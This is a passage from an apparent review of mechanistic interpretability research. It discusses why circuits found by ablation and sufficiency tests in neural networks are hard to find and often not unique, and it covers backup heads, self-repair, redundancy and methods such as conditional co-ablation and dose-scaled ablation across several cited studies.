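The questions about removing neurons and about hitting every sufficient circuit would be the same if the test were monotone. Adolfi and colleagues do not assume monotonicity, so the two questions are separate here.

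The hard questions remain hard even for shallow networks. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a sufficient circuit of bounded size is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input instead of just one. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

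ACDC, a widely used method from 2023, removes connections one at a time whenever the effect on the output is small. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which contain at least one part that matters but may contain many that don't. They add that researchers can translate the NP-complete questions about single inputs into logical satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist.

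The hardness results concern the worst case, and a trained network may have structure that makes its circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Much of the difficulty comes from asking for a small circuit. If the test is monotone, one greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit in n tests. Even then, finding the smallest circuit is a hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete. It is therefore much easier to support a claim that a circuit has no removable parts than a claim that no smaller circuit exists.

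### Three counts for a single prediction

Oskin's study of single predictions shows what a practical search can achieve. The model has 36,864 feed-forward neurons and 9,216 attention channels, 46,080 components in all. Each one multiplies a fixed vector by a single number and adds the result to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to the predicted token's logit is therefore

contribution = activation × (the component's fixed vector · the token's readout direction),

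with an adjustment for the final normalization. The contributions of all components add up to a net total, N. Oskin reports three median counts for predictions to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3:

| What the components do | Number | How Oskin counted them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| carry 90 percent of N | 53 | adding contributions, largest first |
| change the answer when removed | 13 | removing components in the same order until the answer changed |
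| reproduce the answer when they alone are active at the position of the prediction | 8 | the search described below |

The count of 53 comes from arithmetic, with no intervention on the model. It also depends heavily on how one treats negative contributions, which in this model total about twenty times N in size. If the researcher counts every contribution by its absolute value, it takes 23,971 components to reach 90 percent of the total.

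The count of 13 comes from a removal test, in which random removals of the same size changed the answer at most 5 percent of the time. Oskin only considered sets that start from the top of the ranking, so some of the 13 may be unnecessary, and a smaller set chosen differently might also change the answer. The median excludes the predictions where no such removal changed the answer. Removing the top components lowered the logit by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions, because the other components compensated for part of the drop.

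The search for a sufficient set has three steps:

1. Start with the components whose removal changed the answer. If no removal did, start with those that carry 90 percent of N.
2. Keep only these components at the position, set the others there to zero, and run the model. If the token does not come out, find the kept component that falls furthest short of its normal contribution, and add the components that supply its input. Repeat until the model gives the token.
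3. Measure how much each kept component matters to the token's lead over its nearest rival. Drop as many of the least important as the set can lose, and repeat until no single removal leaves a sufficient set.

The stopping rule guarantees that the final set is locally minimal, but not that it is subset-minimal, because two members might cancel each other, as in the XOR example. Oskin therefore calls the set sizes upper bounds.

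Random sets of eight never reproduced the token. On roughly one in eight of the predictions that needed any kept components, the search reached its limit without success, after gathering 489 components on average. This is good evidence that simply keeping more components is not enough. But the median therefore leaves out the hardest predictions, which might need far larger sets.

Oskin also tested whether a sufficient set simply produces the same token regardless of context. The test left only the same components active at a position in a different context, where the intact model gives a different answer. They produced the original token in 7 percent of cases, and neither the original token nor the new context's answer in 89 percent. The sets therefore depend on information from their original context, which the attention channels bring in.

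Oskin also tested a background other than zeros, using a linear map fitted from the residual stream at each layer to the stream at the next. The map approximates what a layer would add regardless of the prediction. A simpler search found a median of 18 components against this background and 16 against zeros. These two numbers can be compared with each other but not with 8, which came from a different search on a different sample. Oskin excluded the quarter of predictions for which the map alone gave the right token. The small size of the sets is therefore not just a result of using zeros.

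Several other limits apply:

- The initial ranking credits only direct contributions to the answer, so it overlooks components that work through others. The repair step can bring some of them back.
- Less confident predictions depend on more components.
- Counting whole attention heads instead of channels reduces the 53 to 24.
- The search checks at every step whether a known answer survives. It shows that a sufficient set exists but cannot predict one in advance.

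Oskin repeated the measurement on twelve models from other developers, ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and found sufficient sets of 2 to 16 components. On twelve-layer networks, the search took a few dozen runs of the model. On a 24-layer network, it still had no final answer for a minority of predictions after ten times as many runs.

### Different searches, different circuits

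When Oskin started the same search from a random set of components, it succeeded about as often (for 85 percent of predictions, against 89 percent) and found sets of the same median size, but they were often different sets. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in at least one of the two sets, was 0.31, and a fifth of the pairs shared no components. Random sets of the same sizes would overlap by 0.0004.

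If the test is monotone and two sufficient sets are disjoint, no single component at that position is necessary. Any blocking set must include a component from each sufficient set, so it needs at least two members. Ablating components one at a time therefore could not have found the mechanism for a fifth of these predictions.

In very small networks, researchers can count every sufficient circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran each possible circuit as a separate network. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and, for each circuit, an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network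 on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to four tasks. In part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because they include circuits that contain other circuits. The six-part XOR example has 16 sufficient circuits but only 5 subset-minimal ones. Some disagreement remains even among those 5, since three of them, {v1}, {v2, v4} and {v3, v5}, have no part in common. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their networks.

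*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applied exhaustive counting to pretrained language models by limiting it to 12 chosen neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer "Scar". Copying the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" usually made the model prefer "Simba". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

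All 12 neurons were rarely needed. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough to change the answer of Qwen3-1.7B, while Llama-3.2-1B needed at least 8 and Gemma-3-1B at least 7. Of the questions on which the whole group worked, 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 respectively had two subset-minimal sets with no neuron in common. (Copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is disruption.)

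Two disjoint sets can belong to the same mechanism. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, and a sum with a threshold can have many minimal sets. Suppose that each of 12 neurons adds 1 and the answer changes at a total of 4. Any 4 neurons then form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 495 such sets, and up to three can be disjoint, but all of them draw on one pool of interchangeable contributions. This would also explain why disjoint sets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more sure (4 of 13). When the model is less sure, fewer neurons are needed to change the answer, so disjoint sets are easier to form. If the threshold in the example were 7, two disjoint sets would need 14 neurons, more than the 12 available. Yavuz chose the boundary between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs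 confirmation.

Makou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about whole circuits. They ran ACDC repeatedly on their copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. Even when they sampled new prompts from words of similar frequency, the overlap between two circuits averaged only 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Using words of a different frequency lowered the overlap only slightly more. Connections that appeared for just one frequency range helped almost as much on the other ranges. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

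They conclude that ACDC samples from a class of interchangeable circuits, and that small differences between prompts determine which of several equivalent connections it keeps. To check that their analysis could detect different mechanisms, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The analysis detected the difference. It could still have missed differences between token positions or between directions inside a component.

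Circuits overlap much less when the search is designed to avoid earlier ones. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a search on the indirect object task in GPT-2 with a penalty for reusing connections from a previous circuit. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections across both. With everything else set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. Without either circuit, the rest of the model did so about 46 percent of the time, close to chance.

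Since removing either circuit destroys the behavior, a monotone test would require the two to overlap, and they do. Another result makes it less likely that a fixed core, such as the 96 connections they share, is the real mechanism. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a circuit of three connections, and when they excluded any one of the three, the search still found good circuits.

They infer that the model normally performs the task through many mechanisms at once. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that many sufficient circuits exist. A model with more than 95 percent of its connections silenced is not operating normally, and their accuracy measure depends only on which of two names the model ranks higher. Their search also optimizes circuits for the task, so it may have created some of them rather than found them. A control with random weights, like Chang and Bergen's, would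 show how much of the variety comes from the search.

The number of minimal sets also depends on how strict the test is. *ApproxBrain* examined a published circuit of 148 neurons that produces walking in a simulated fly. At a tolerance of 0.05 on the loss of the walking rhythm, its search found no alternative of similar size. At 0.10, it found several with 148 or 149 neurons.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters. If an explanation is only needed to predict what the network will do or to steer it, any of several circuits may be good enough. Uniqueness does matter to someone who wants to delete a capability, because deleting it requires a blocking set.

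### Does membership make a part a feature?

In the toy network, greedy pruning returns {A, B2} if it tries removing B1 first and {A, B1} if it tries removing B2 first. If we defined a feature as any member of the minimal sufficient set that a search returns, whether B1 counted as a feature would depend on the order in which someone listed the components. What counted as a feature would depend on the starting point in Oskin's study, and on the sample of prompts in Makou and colleagues' study. Membership in one such set shows that a part can help produce the behavior, but it can't define a feature.

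Requiring a feature to belong to every sufficient set removes this dependence on the search. In the toy network, however, only A would qualify, so the requirement amounts to the necessity test for single parts, which also misses B1 and B2. If two sufficient sets are disjoint, no feature would qualify.

A more lenient rule would accept any part that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which admits A, B1 and B2. If the test is monotone, these are exactly the parts that belong to at least one minimal blocking set, so the rule selects the same parts whether it is defined by sufficiency or by joint necessity. For example, B1 belongs to the minimal sufficient set {A, B1}. Removing B1 and everything outside that set leaves only A, which is not sufficient, so the removed parts form a blocking set. Putting B1 back restores the behavior, so every minimal blocking set among the removed parts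 must include B1. The same argument applies to any member of any minimal sufficient set, and swapping the roles of sufficient and blocking sets proves the converse.

The lenient rule, which counts a part if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, is hard to apply. Finding one such set is enough to include a part, but excluding it requires showing that no minimal set contains it. The rule may also admit a large share of the network, including parts that could do the job but never do it in the intact model.

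*ApproxBrain* suggests reporting the whole family of sets instead of a single circuit: how many the search found, how much they overlap, and which neurons appear in at least a given fraction of the best ones. This is more informative, but the fractions depend partly on how the search is done. Makou and colleagues found a shared core across repeated runs of ACDC, but when Chen, Jin and colleagues penalized their search for selecting the same connections again, most of the overlap disappeared.

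## Why can a part be sufficient when removing it changes little?

In the toy network, switching on B1 while A is working produces the behavior, but removing B1 from the intact network doesn't change the score because B2 does the second job in its absence. If B2 was already doing that job alongside B1, the network is redundant. If B2 was inactive and started only when B1 was removed, the network shows self-repair. The score after removal is 1 in both cases, so an experimenter has to measure B2's output to distinguish them. That output stays the same under redundancy and changes under self-repair.

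Mueller links these two cases to two kinds of cause that philosophers distinguish. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock is enough to break it. If the rocks hit together, the shattering is overdetermined, because both took part and each was enough. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle had she not thrown. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the preempting cause and miss the backup. But if the backup takes over completely, removing the preempting cause changes nothing either, so ablation finds that cause only when the backup does the job less well.

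### Backup heads

The backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit are such a reserve. To check that they had not missed any name mover heads, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew of together, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. With those heads ablated, they searched again for heads that directly affect the logits, and called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

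In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two copied the giver's name from its first or its second mention. Some of the backups were therefore already helping, which is redundancy, but this doesn't show how much they changed after the ablation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in its version of the experiment. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 percent, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads were already contributing 0.57 before the removal, and the increase of 1.11 is self-repair.

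To test whether this change mattered, they removed the name movers and then froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Under pure redundancy, the backup heads' outputs would not have changed, so freezing them would have had no effect. Freezing therefore helps tell the two causes apart. The loss was smaller than 1.11, perhaps because other parts of the model adjusted in turn.

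### How much of the loss later layers restore

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a larger model on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer they compared two quantities:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed.
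- The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also removes input that later layers use. In some examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

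Attention layers did more of the compensating when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward layers having a weaker effect.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness to missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, so it doesn't require dropout. They suggest that training may occasionally break components by itself, which would also reward robustness, but they did not test this.

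They use a small model to show that a total effect of zero can have two different explanations. A component x normally takes the value of the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is the response of the rest of the network. Under erasure, f = −x, so the rest of the network always cancels x. Under self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. The table gives y for both rules and adds a denoising test, in which the experimenter sets x = 1 in a run where u = 0.

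| Rule | u = 1, intact | u = 1, x set to 0 | u = 0, intact | u = 0, x set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing x changes nothing under either rule, but restoring x produces the output under self-repair and not under erasure. A component that seems unimportant when ablated may therefore be sufficient to produce the behavior or may have no effect on it, and only the sufficiency test can distinguish the two cases. In a real model the cancellation is usually partial, so the contrast is less clear.

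### What produces the compensation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from single tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to individual heads. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They ablated heads in several families of models, using activations from unrelated text, and found that many heads in later layers were partly repaired. (Oskin's removals, which lowered the logit by only about half the predicted amount, fit this pattern.)

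For a single head, the repair also ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's entire contribution on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. No rule such as "late heads are 70 percent repaired" held up. The researchers traced the repair to at least two mechanisms.

One is normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the factor falls to some smaller S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If DE is the head's direct effect, and no other component responds, the change in the logit is

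(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in DE.

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. This can happen even in the last layer, with no later component to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication because it depends on capping extreme values. The figure also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S shrank on 91 percent of tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, and on every token when they replaced it with zeros.

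The other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, is the reduced suppression that McGrath and colleagues saw in feed-forward layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. However, different prompts involved different neurons, and many other neurons changed slightly in ways that largely canceled out.

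Neither mechanism requires a component dedicated to replacing another. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a third idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves the prediction held in the residual stream. Several heads could then be capable of the same improvement, and the first of them would make it and add a signal to the stream that keeps later heads from repeating it. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is absent and the next head makes the improvement instead.

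They give some evidence for this. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. The backups also copy names on some ordinary text with nothing ablated. But they report informally that heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated sequences do not seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis would apply to only some functions.

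### A rival account: every ablation is a dose

Ablating a component shows only what happens at one setting, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on when another part fails from a component that always responds in proportion to that part. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of the intervention in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that most apparent self-repair is a proportional response already present in the intact model.

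They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner of the opposite truth value that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

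λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes what distinguishes the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight, which pushes more toward the right answer as the core's signal weakens. They call one with positive γ a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

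Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. A backup that stayed idle until the core failed would instead have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. γ also tended to be larger in magnitude where the core's output vector lined up with the later component's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests that the connection exists before anyone intervenes.

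The dose also explains why ordinary ablations give inconsistent results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, so that m is 6. Setting the activation to zero gives the true statement a dose of −3, well past the partner's value. It gives the false statement a dose of +3, which triples the signal the experimenter meant to delete. Setting the activation to the mean works better on average, but the dose still varies from pair to pair because it depends on each pair's contrast.

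The 68 components make up 84 percent of the 81 tested, not 84 percent of all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 because their weights raised or lowered words related to truth and falsity, and studied them on one task at one position in the prompt. They also tested the circuit from the indirect object task, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes.

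They found that renormalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30 percent is consistent with this because it is a share of a head's direct effect, not of the compensation. The interventions also differ, since replacing a neuron's value with its partner's does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

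Other evidence supports part of this account. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions, and 0 means unrelated ones). Scaling the earlier layer's output up or down changed the opposition almost linearly.

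When Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier layer's output entirely, however, the similarity turned positive in some layers, so the next layer was writing some of what was missing. If the next layer had only stopped opposing the earlier one, the similarity would have been near zero. They caution that such an extreme change may trigger a separate repair mechanism. They also found no systematic reversal between adjacent layers in GPT-2, so this pattern can't explain the original backup heads.

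Ahmad and colleagues make a good case that compensation can happen without any component switching on. But their definition of a counterweight covers two kinds of component. When the core weakens, one kind opposes the answer less, while the other already supports the answer and supports it more, as the backup name movers do when their contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Both have negative slopes, but only the second kind can help produce the behavior. The straight line describes how a backup's contribution grows, but it doesn't show whether the backup can produce the behavior.

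### Finding backups by removing the primary circuit first

A backup that is completely idle in the intact model looks exactly like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always tell them apart. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice:

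score = effect of ablating the candidate after the primary circuit is removed − effect of ablating it in the intact model.

Suppose B1 is the primary circuit in the toy network. Ablating A lowers performance by 0.5 with or without B1, so A scores 0. Ablating B2 has no effect while B1 is present but lowers performance by 0.5 after B1 is removed, so B2 scores 0.5. The method finds B2 whether it was already contributing or started only when B1 was removed, so separating redundancy from self-repair still requires a test like freezing.

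Gong and colleagues tried to identify the eight backup name movers among the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Ranking | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
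| Ablation effect measured only after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The backups seem to respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any sufficiently large disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the model's output. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of only 0.40. Holding normalization fixed raised the name movers' score to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain that score either.

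This rules out an explanation based on the overall size of the intervention, but not the one from Ahmad and colleagues. Their dose is the change in one signal, and removing unrelated heads may not change that signal. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers, which both accounts predict.

The backups also make the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues compared how much the full model and a circuit lose when the name movers are removed. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the eight heads their method ranked highest. Adding heads ranked only by their effect after removal narrowed the gap more, to 0.18, but removing those heads did not reproduce the effect of removing the known backups.

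The results outside this one circuit are weaker. Across four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed in direction with a freezing test in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for continuing repeated sequences helped more than adding random heads, but in only five did it help more than adding the next-strongest heads of the same kind. Researchers must also have found the primary circuit before they can use the method.

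### A group that can lose any one member

Redundancy is harder to find than a backup because there may be no primary circuit to remove. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons instead of single neurons. They estimated which neurons mattered most for each of ten million prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, then grouped those that appeared together unusually often.

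One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and after "an" it promotes words that start with a vowel. To test it, researchers ablated all the other feed-forward neurons in those six layers at the last token, except four that matter for a large share of all prompts. They then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed their tests. They scored each combination by the KL divergence between its prediction and the original one, which is 0 when the two are identical.

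| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| the strongest and second-strongest | 0.07 |
| the strongest alone | 0.68 |
| all but the strongest and second-strongest | 0.65 |
| none | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron restores most of the prediction by itself, yet the group works almost as well without it. Even a pair of neurons that doesn't include the strongest brings the divergence down to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions.

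This pattern can occur even when the neurons aren't exact duplicates. Suppose two neurons each add 6 to a total that starts at −4, and a logistic function turns the total into a probability. With neither neuron the probability is 0.02, with one it is 0.88, and with both it is above 0.99. Whichever neuron is added first therefore makes a large difference to the probability and the second makes a small one, although both add the same amount to the total. Mueller makes the same point about neurons whose combined effect levels off.

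The "an" group may not be free of self-repair. Shilov and colleagues did not freeze the remaining neurons, so neurons in later layers and components outside the six layers could respond to the loss of an earlier neuron. Not all groups are this redundant. In a group that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### When restoring works and ablating does nothing

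A component can be sufficient but seem unnecessary even if it has no backup. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies skills that each consist of 20 learned vectors placed before a language model's input. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighboring digits. Skills that worked well alone almost always failed when the model had to apply two in a single call. Average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent, compared with 88 to 100 percent when the model used separate calls.

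The researchers tried to repair the failures by copying in internal states from runs in which a skill worked. Accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases, and in 18 of those it was also higher than when they copied in states from the wrong skill. But when they replaced selected readouts of the internal state with averages, none of 32 cases changed.

Redundancy or self-repair could produce this result. So could an ablation aimed at the wrong place, since the transplants and ablations did not cover exactly the same cases. The transplanted state might also have worked by a route that the model does not normally use. *When Skills Fail to Compose* does not treat a successful restoration as evidence of how the natural failure arises, and the transplant analysis was exploratory. Without a freezing test or ablations of several parts together, an ablation that changes little is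 weak evidence that the model has a backup.

### Testing combinations

Mueller concludes that researchers can be sure of finding the whole mechanism only if they test every combination of components. This is correct in principle, because removing only part of a blocking set may show no effect. But the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Shilov and colleagues could test all 64 combinations of six neurons, but the largest group they allowed, 128 neurons, has about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations.

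Preemption is the easier case because a researcher can remove the parts already found and look for new ones. Conditional co-ablation does this with two ablations per candidate, so testing 141 heads with a known primary circuit takes 284 evaluations, including two reference runs. Overdetermination is harder because there is no known part to remove first. Besides injecting activations, Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets of components and more varied prompts. Varied prompts can help distinguish components that respond to different things but have the same effect on a narrow set of inputs, such as one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms.

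In 2024, Mueller noted that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The "an" group comes close to demonstrating it, although the doubt about self-repair remains. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any one of them changes the effect measurably. But researchers often apply a cutoff to decide which components belong in the circuit, even after using a continuous measure, and redundant components are likely to fall below it.

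Ablating one component at a time keeps the search manageable but can miss some components. Mueller argues that these omissions would not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, this method will consistently miss those kinds.

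## Why can a part be necessary yet unable to produce the behavior?

Removing a part can destroy a behavior that the part can't produce alone. In the toy network, removing A ends the behavior, but A alone scores only 0.5 because it is one of several required inputs. Other parts are necessary because they supply something almost any behavior needs, such as a usable representation of the current word. A part that carries no information about the task can also appear necessary, because ablating it feeds later layers values unlike any that occurred in training. An ablation experiment alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

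### One of several required inputs

*Retrieval and competition* describes a small protein model that predicts a hidden first amino acid, almost always as methionine. Zeroing one sixth-layer head, L6H8, at the hidden position broke this prediction in about 65 percent of sequences. But L6H8 by itself rescued only 5 percent of predictions, while a first-layer head, L1H8, rescued 50 percent and the two together rescued all of them. Adding both heads' outputs without letting L1H8 influence L6H8 rescued 15 percent. L1H8 helps build the query, the vector that determines which positions L6H8 reads from, so L6H8 can't function properly without L1H8.

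*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) reports a similar case in a transformer with 16 attention heads. The model classifies jets, the sprays of particles from a collision, by whether a top quark produced them. Removing head L1H3 lowered the logit difference by 1.47, almost as much as removing the most important head, L0H1 (1.49). Rai and Ganguly then silenced all the heads and restored six of them one at a time. They scored each stage by the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random other jet (0.5 is chance, and the full model scores 0.979).

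| Head added | Score |
| --- | --- |
| L0H1 | 0.868 |
| L3H3 | 0.892 |
| L1H0 | 0.905 |
| L0H2 | 0.909 |
| L1H3 | 0.947 |
| L1H1 | 0.953 |

Adding head L1H3 to four other heads contributed 3.8 percentage points, more than any of the three heads added just before it. Rai and Ganguly infer that L1H3 works only when those four heads supply its context. They may be right, but they tried only one order and never scored L1H3 alone, so it might have contributed as much if they had added it second.

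They also cite a denoising score of −2.48 for L1H3, which is weaker evidence than it looks. The score is the patch's effect on the logit difference divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. That gap was only −0.068, because the corrupted jets looked slightly more like top-quark jets than the clean ones did. Since the gap is negative, the negative score means the patch raised the logit difference in favor of "top quark", by about 0.17.

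The method used to ablate several heads at once may also be faulty. For every pair of heads in the same layer, the reported damage from removing both equals the damage from removing only one, to within rounding. This suggests the second ablation overwrote the first. If the same code produced the scores in the table, they need checking too. Even if those scores are correct, eight of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well as the proposed circuit.

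### Easy to break, hard to isolate

Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski ran both tests on three vision-language models, which answer questions about images (*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, 2026). They used pairs of images in which two objects swap places, with questions such as whether the dog is above or below the table. They ranked the attention heads in each model's language part by denoising, then ablated more and more of the top-ranked heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The table gives the median number of heads they had to ablate before normalized faithfulness fell below 0.1 and stayed there.

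| Model | Heads | Ablated in ranked order | Ablated in random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 | 91 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 | 208 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 | 576 |

The necessity curves drop steeply over these first heads and then stay near zero. On some of Gemma's image sets, ablating the top one or two heads pushed the score below zero, so the model ranked the wrong answer above the right one. Ablating four brought the score back to about zero, presumably because the later heads had been counteracting the first.

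In the keep-only test, by contrast, Stöhr and colleagues found no small stand-alone circuit. When they kept the top-ranked heads and ablated the rest, faithfulness was about zero for most circuit sizes and exceeded 0.5 only when they kept 71 to 100 percent of the heads.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* found a similar asymmetry with connections instead of heads. Its prompts were pairs such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or event. The researchers compared the 20 top-ranked connections with other sets of 20 from ranks 21 to 200, counting a circuit as sufficient if its faithfulness was at least 0.85.

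| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Without the most damaging other 20 | Connections in the sufficient circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 1,342 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 16,806 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 4,992 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 12,017 |

The sufficient circuit contained 1.74 percent of Qwen's connections and 7 to 13 percent of the other models'. The researchers also removed the top 20 connections and searched again for a backup circuit, and found none with a faithfulness above 0.06. If the test is monotone, the lack of a backup already follows from the ablation result, because the 20 connections are a blocking set.

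### Does the behavior "live" where ablation destroys it?

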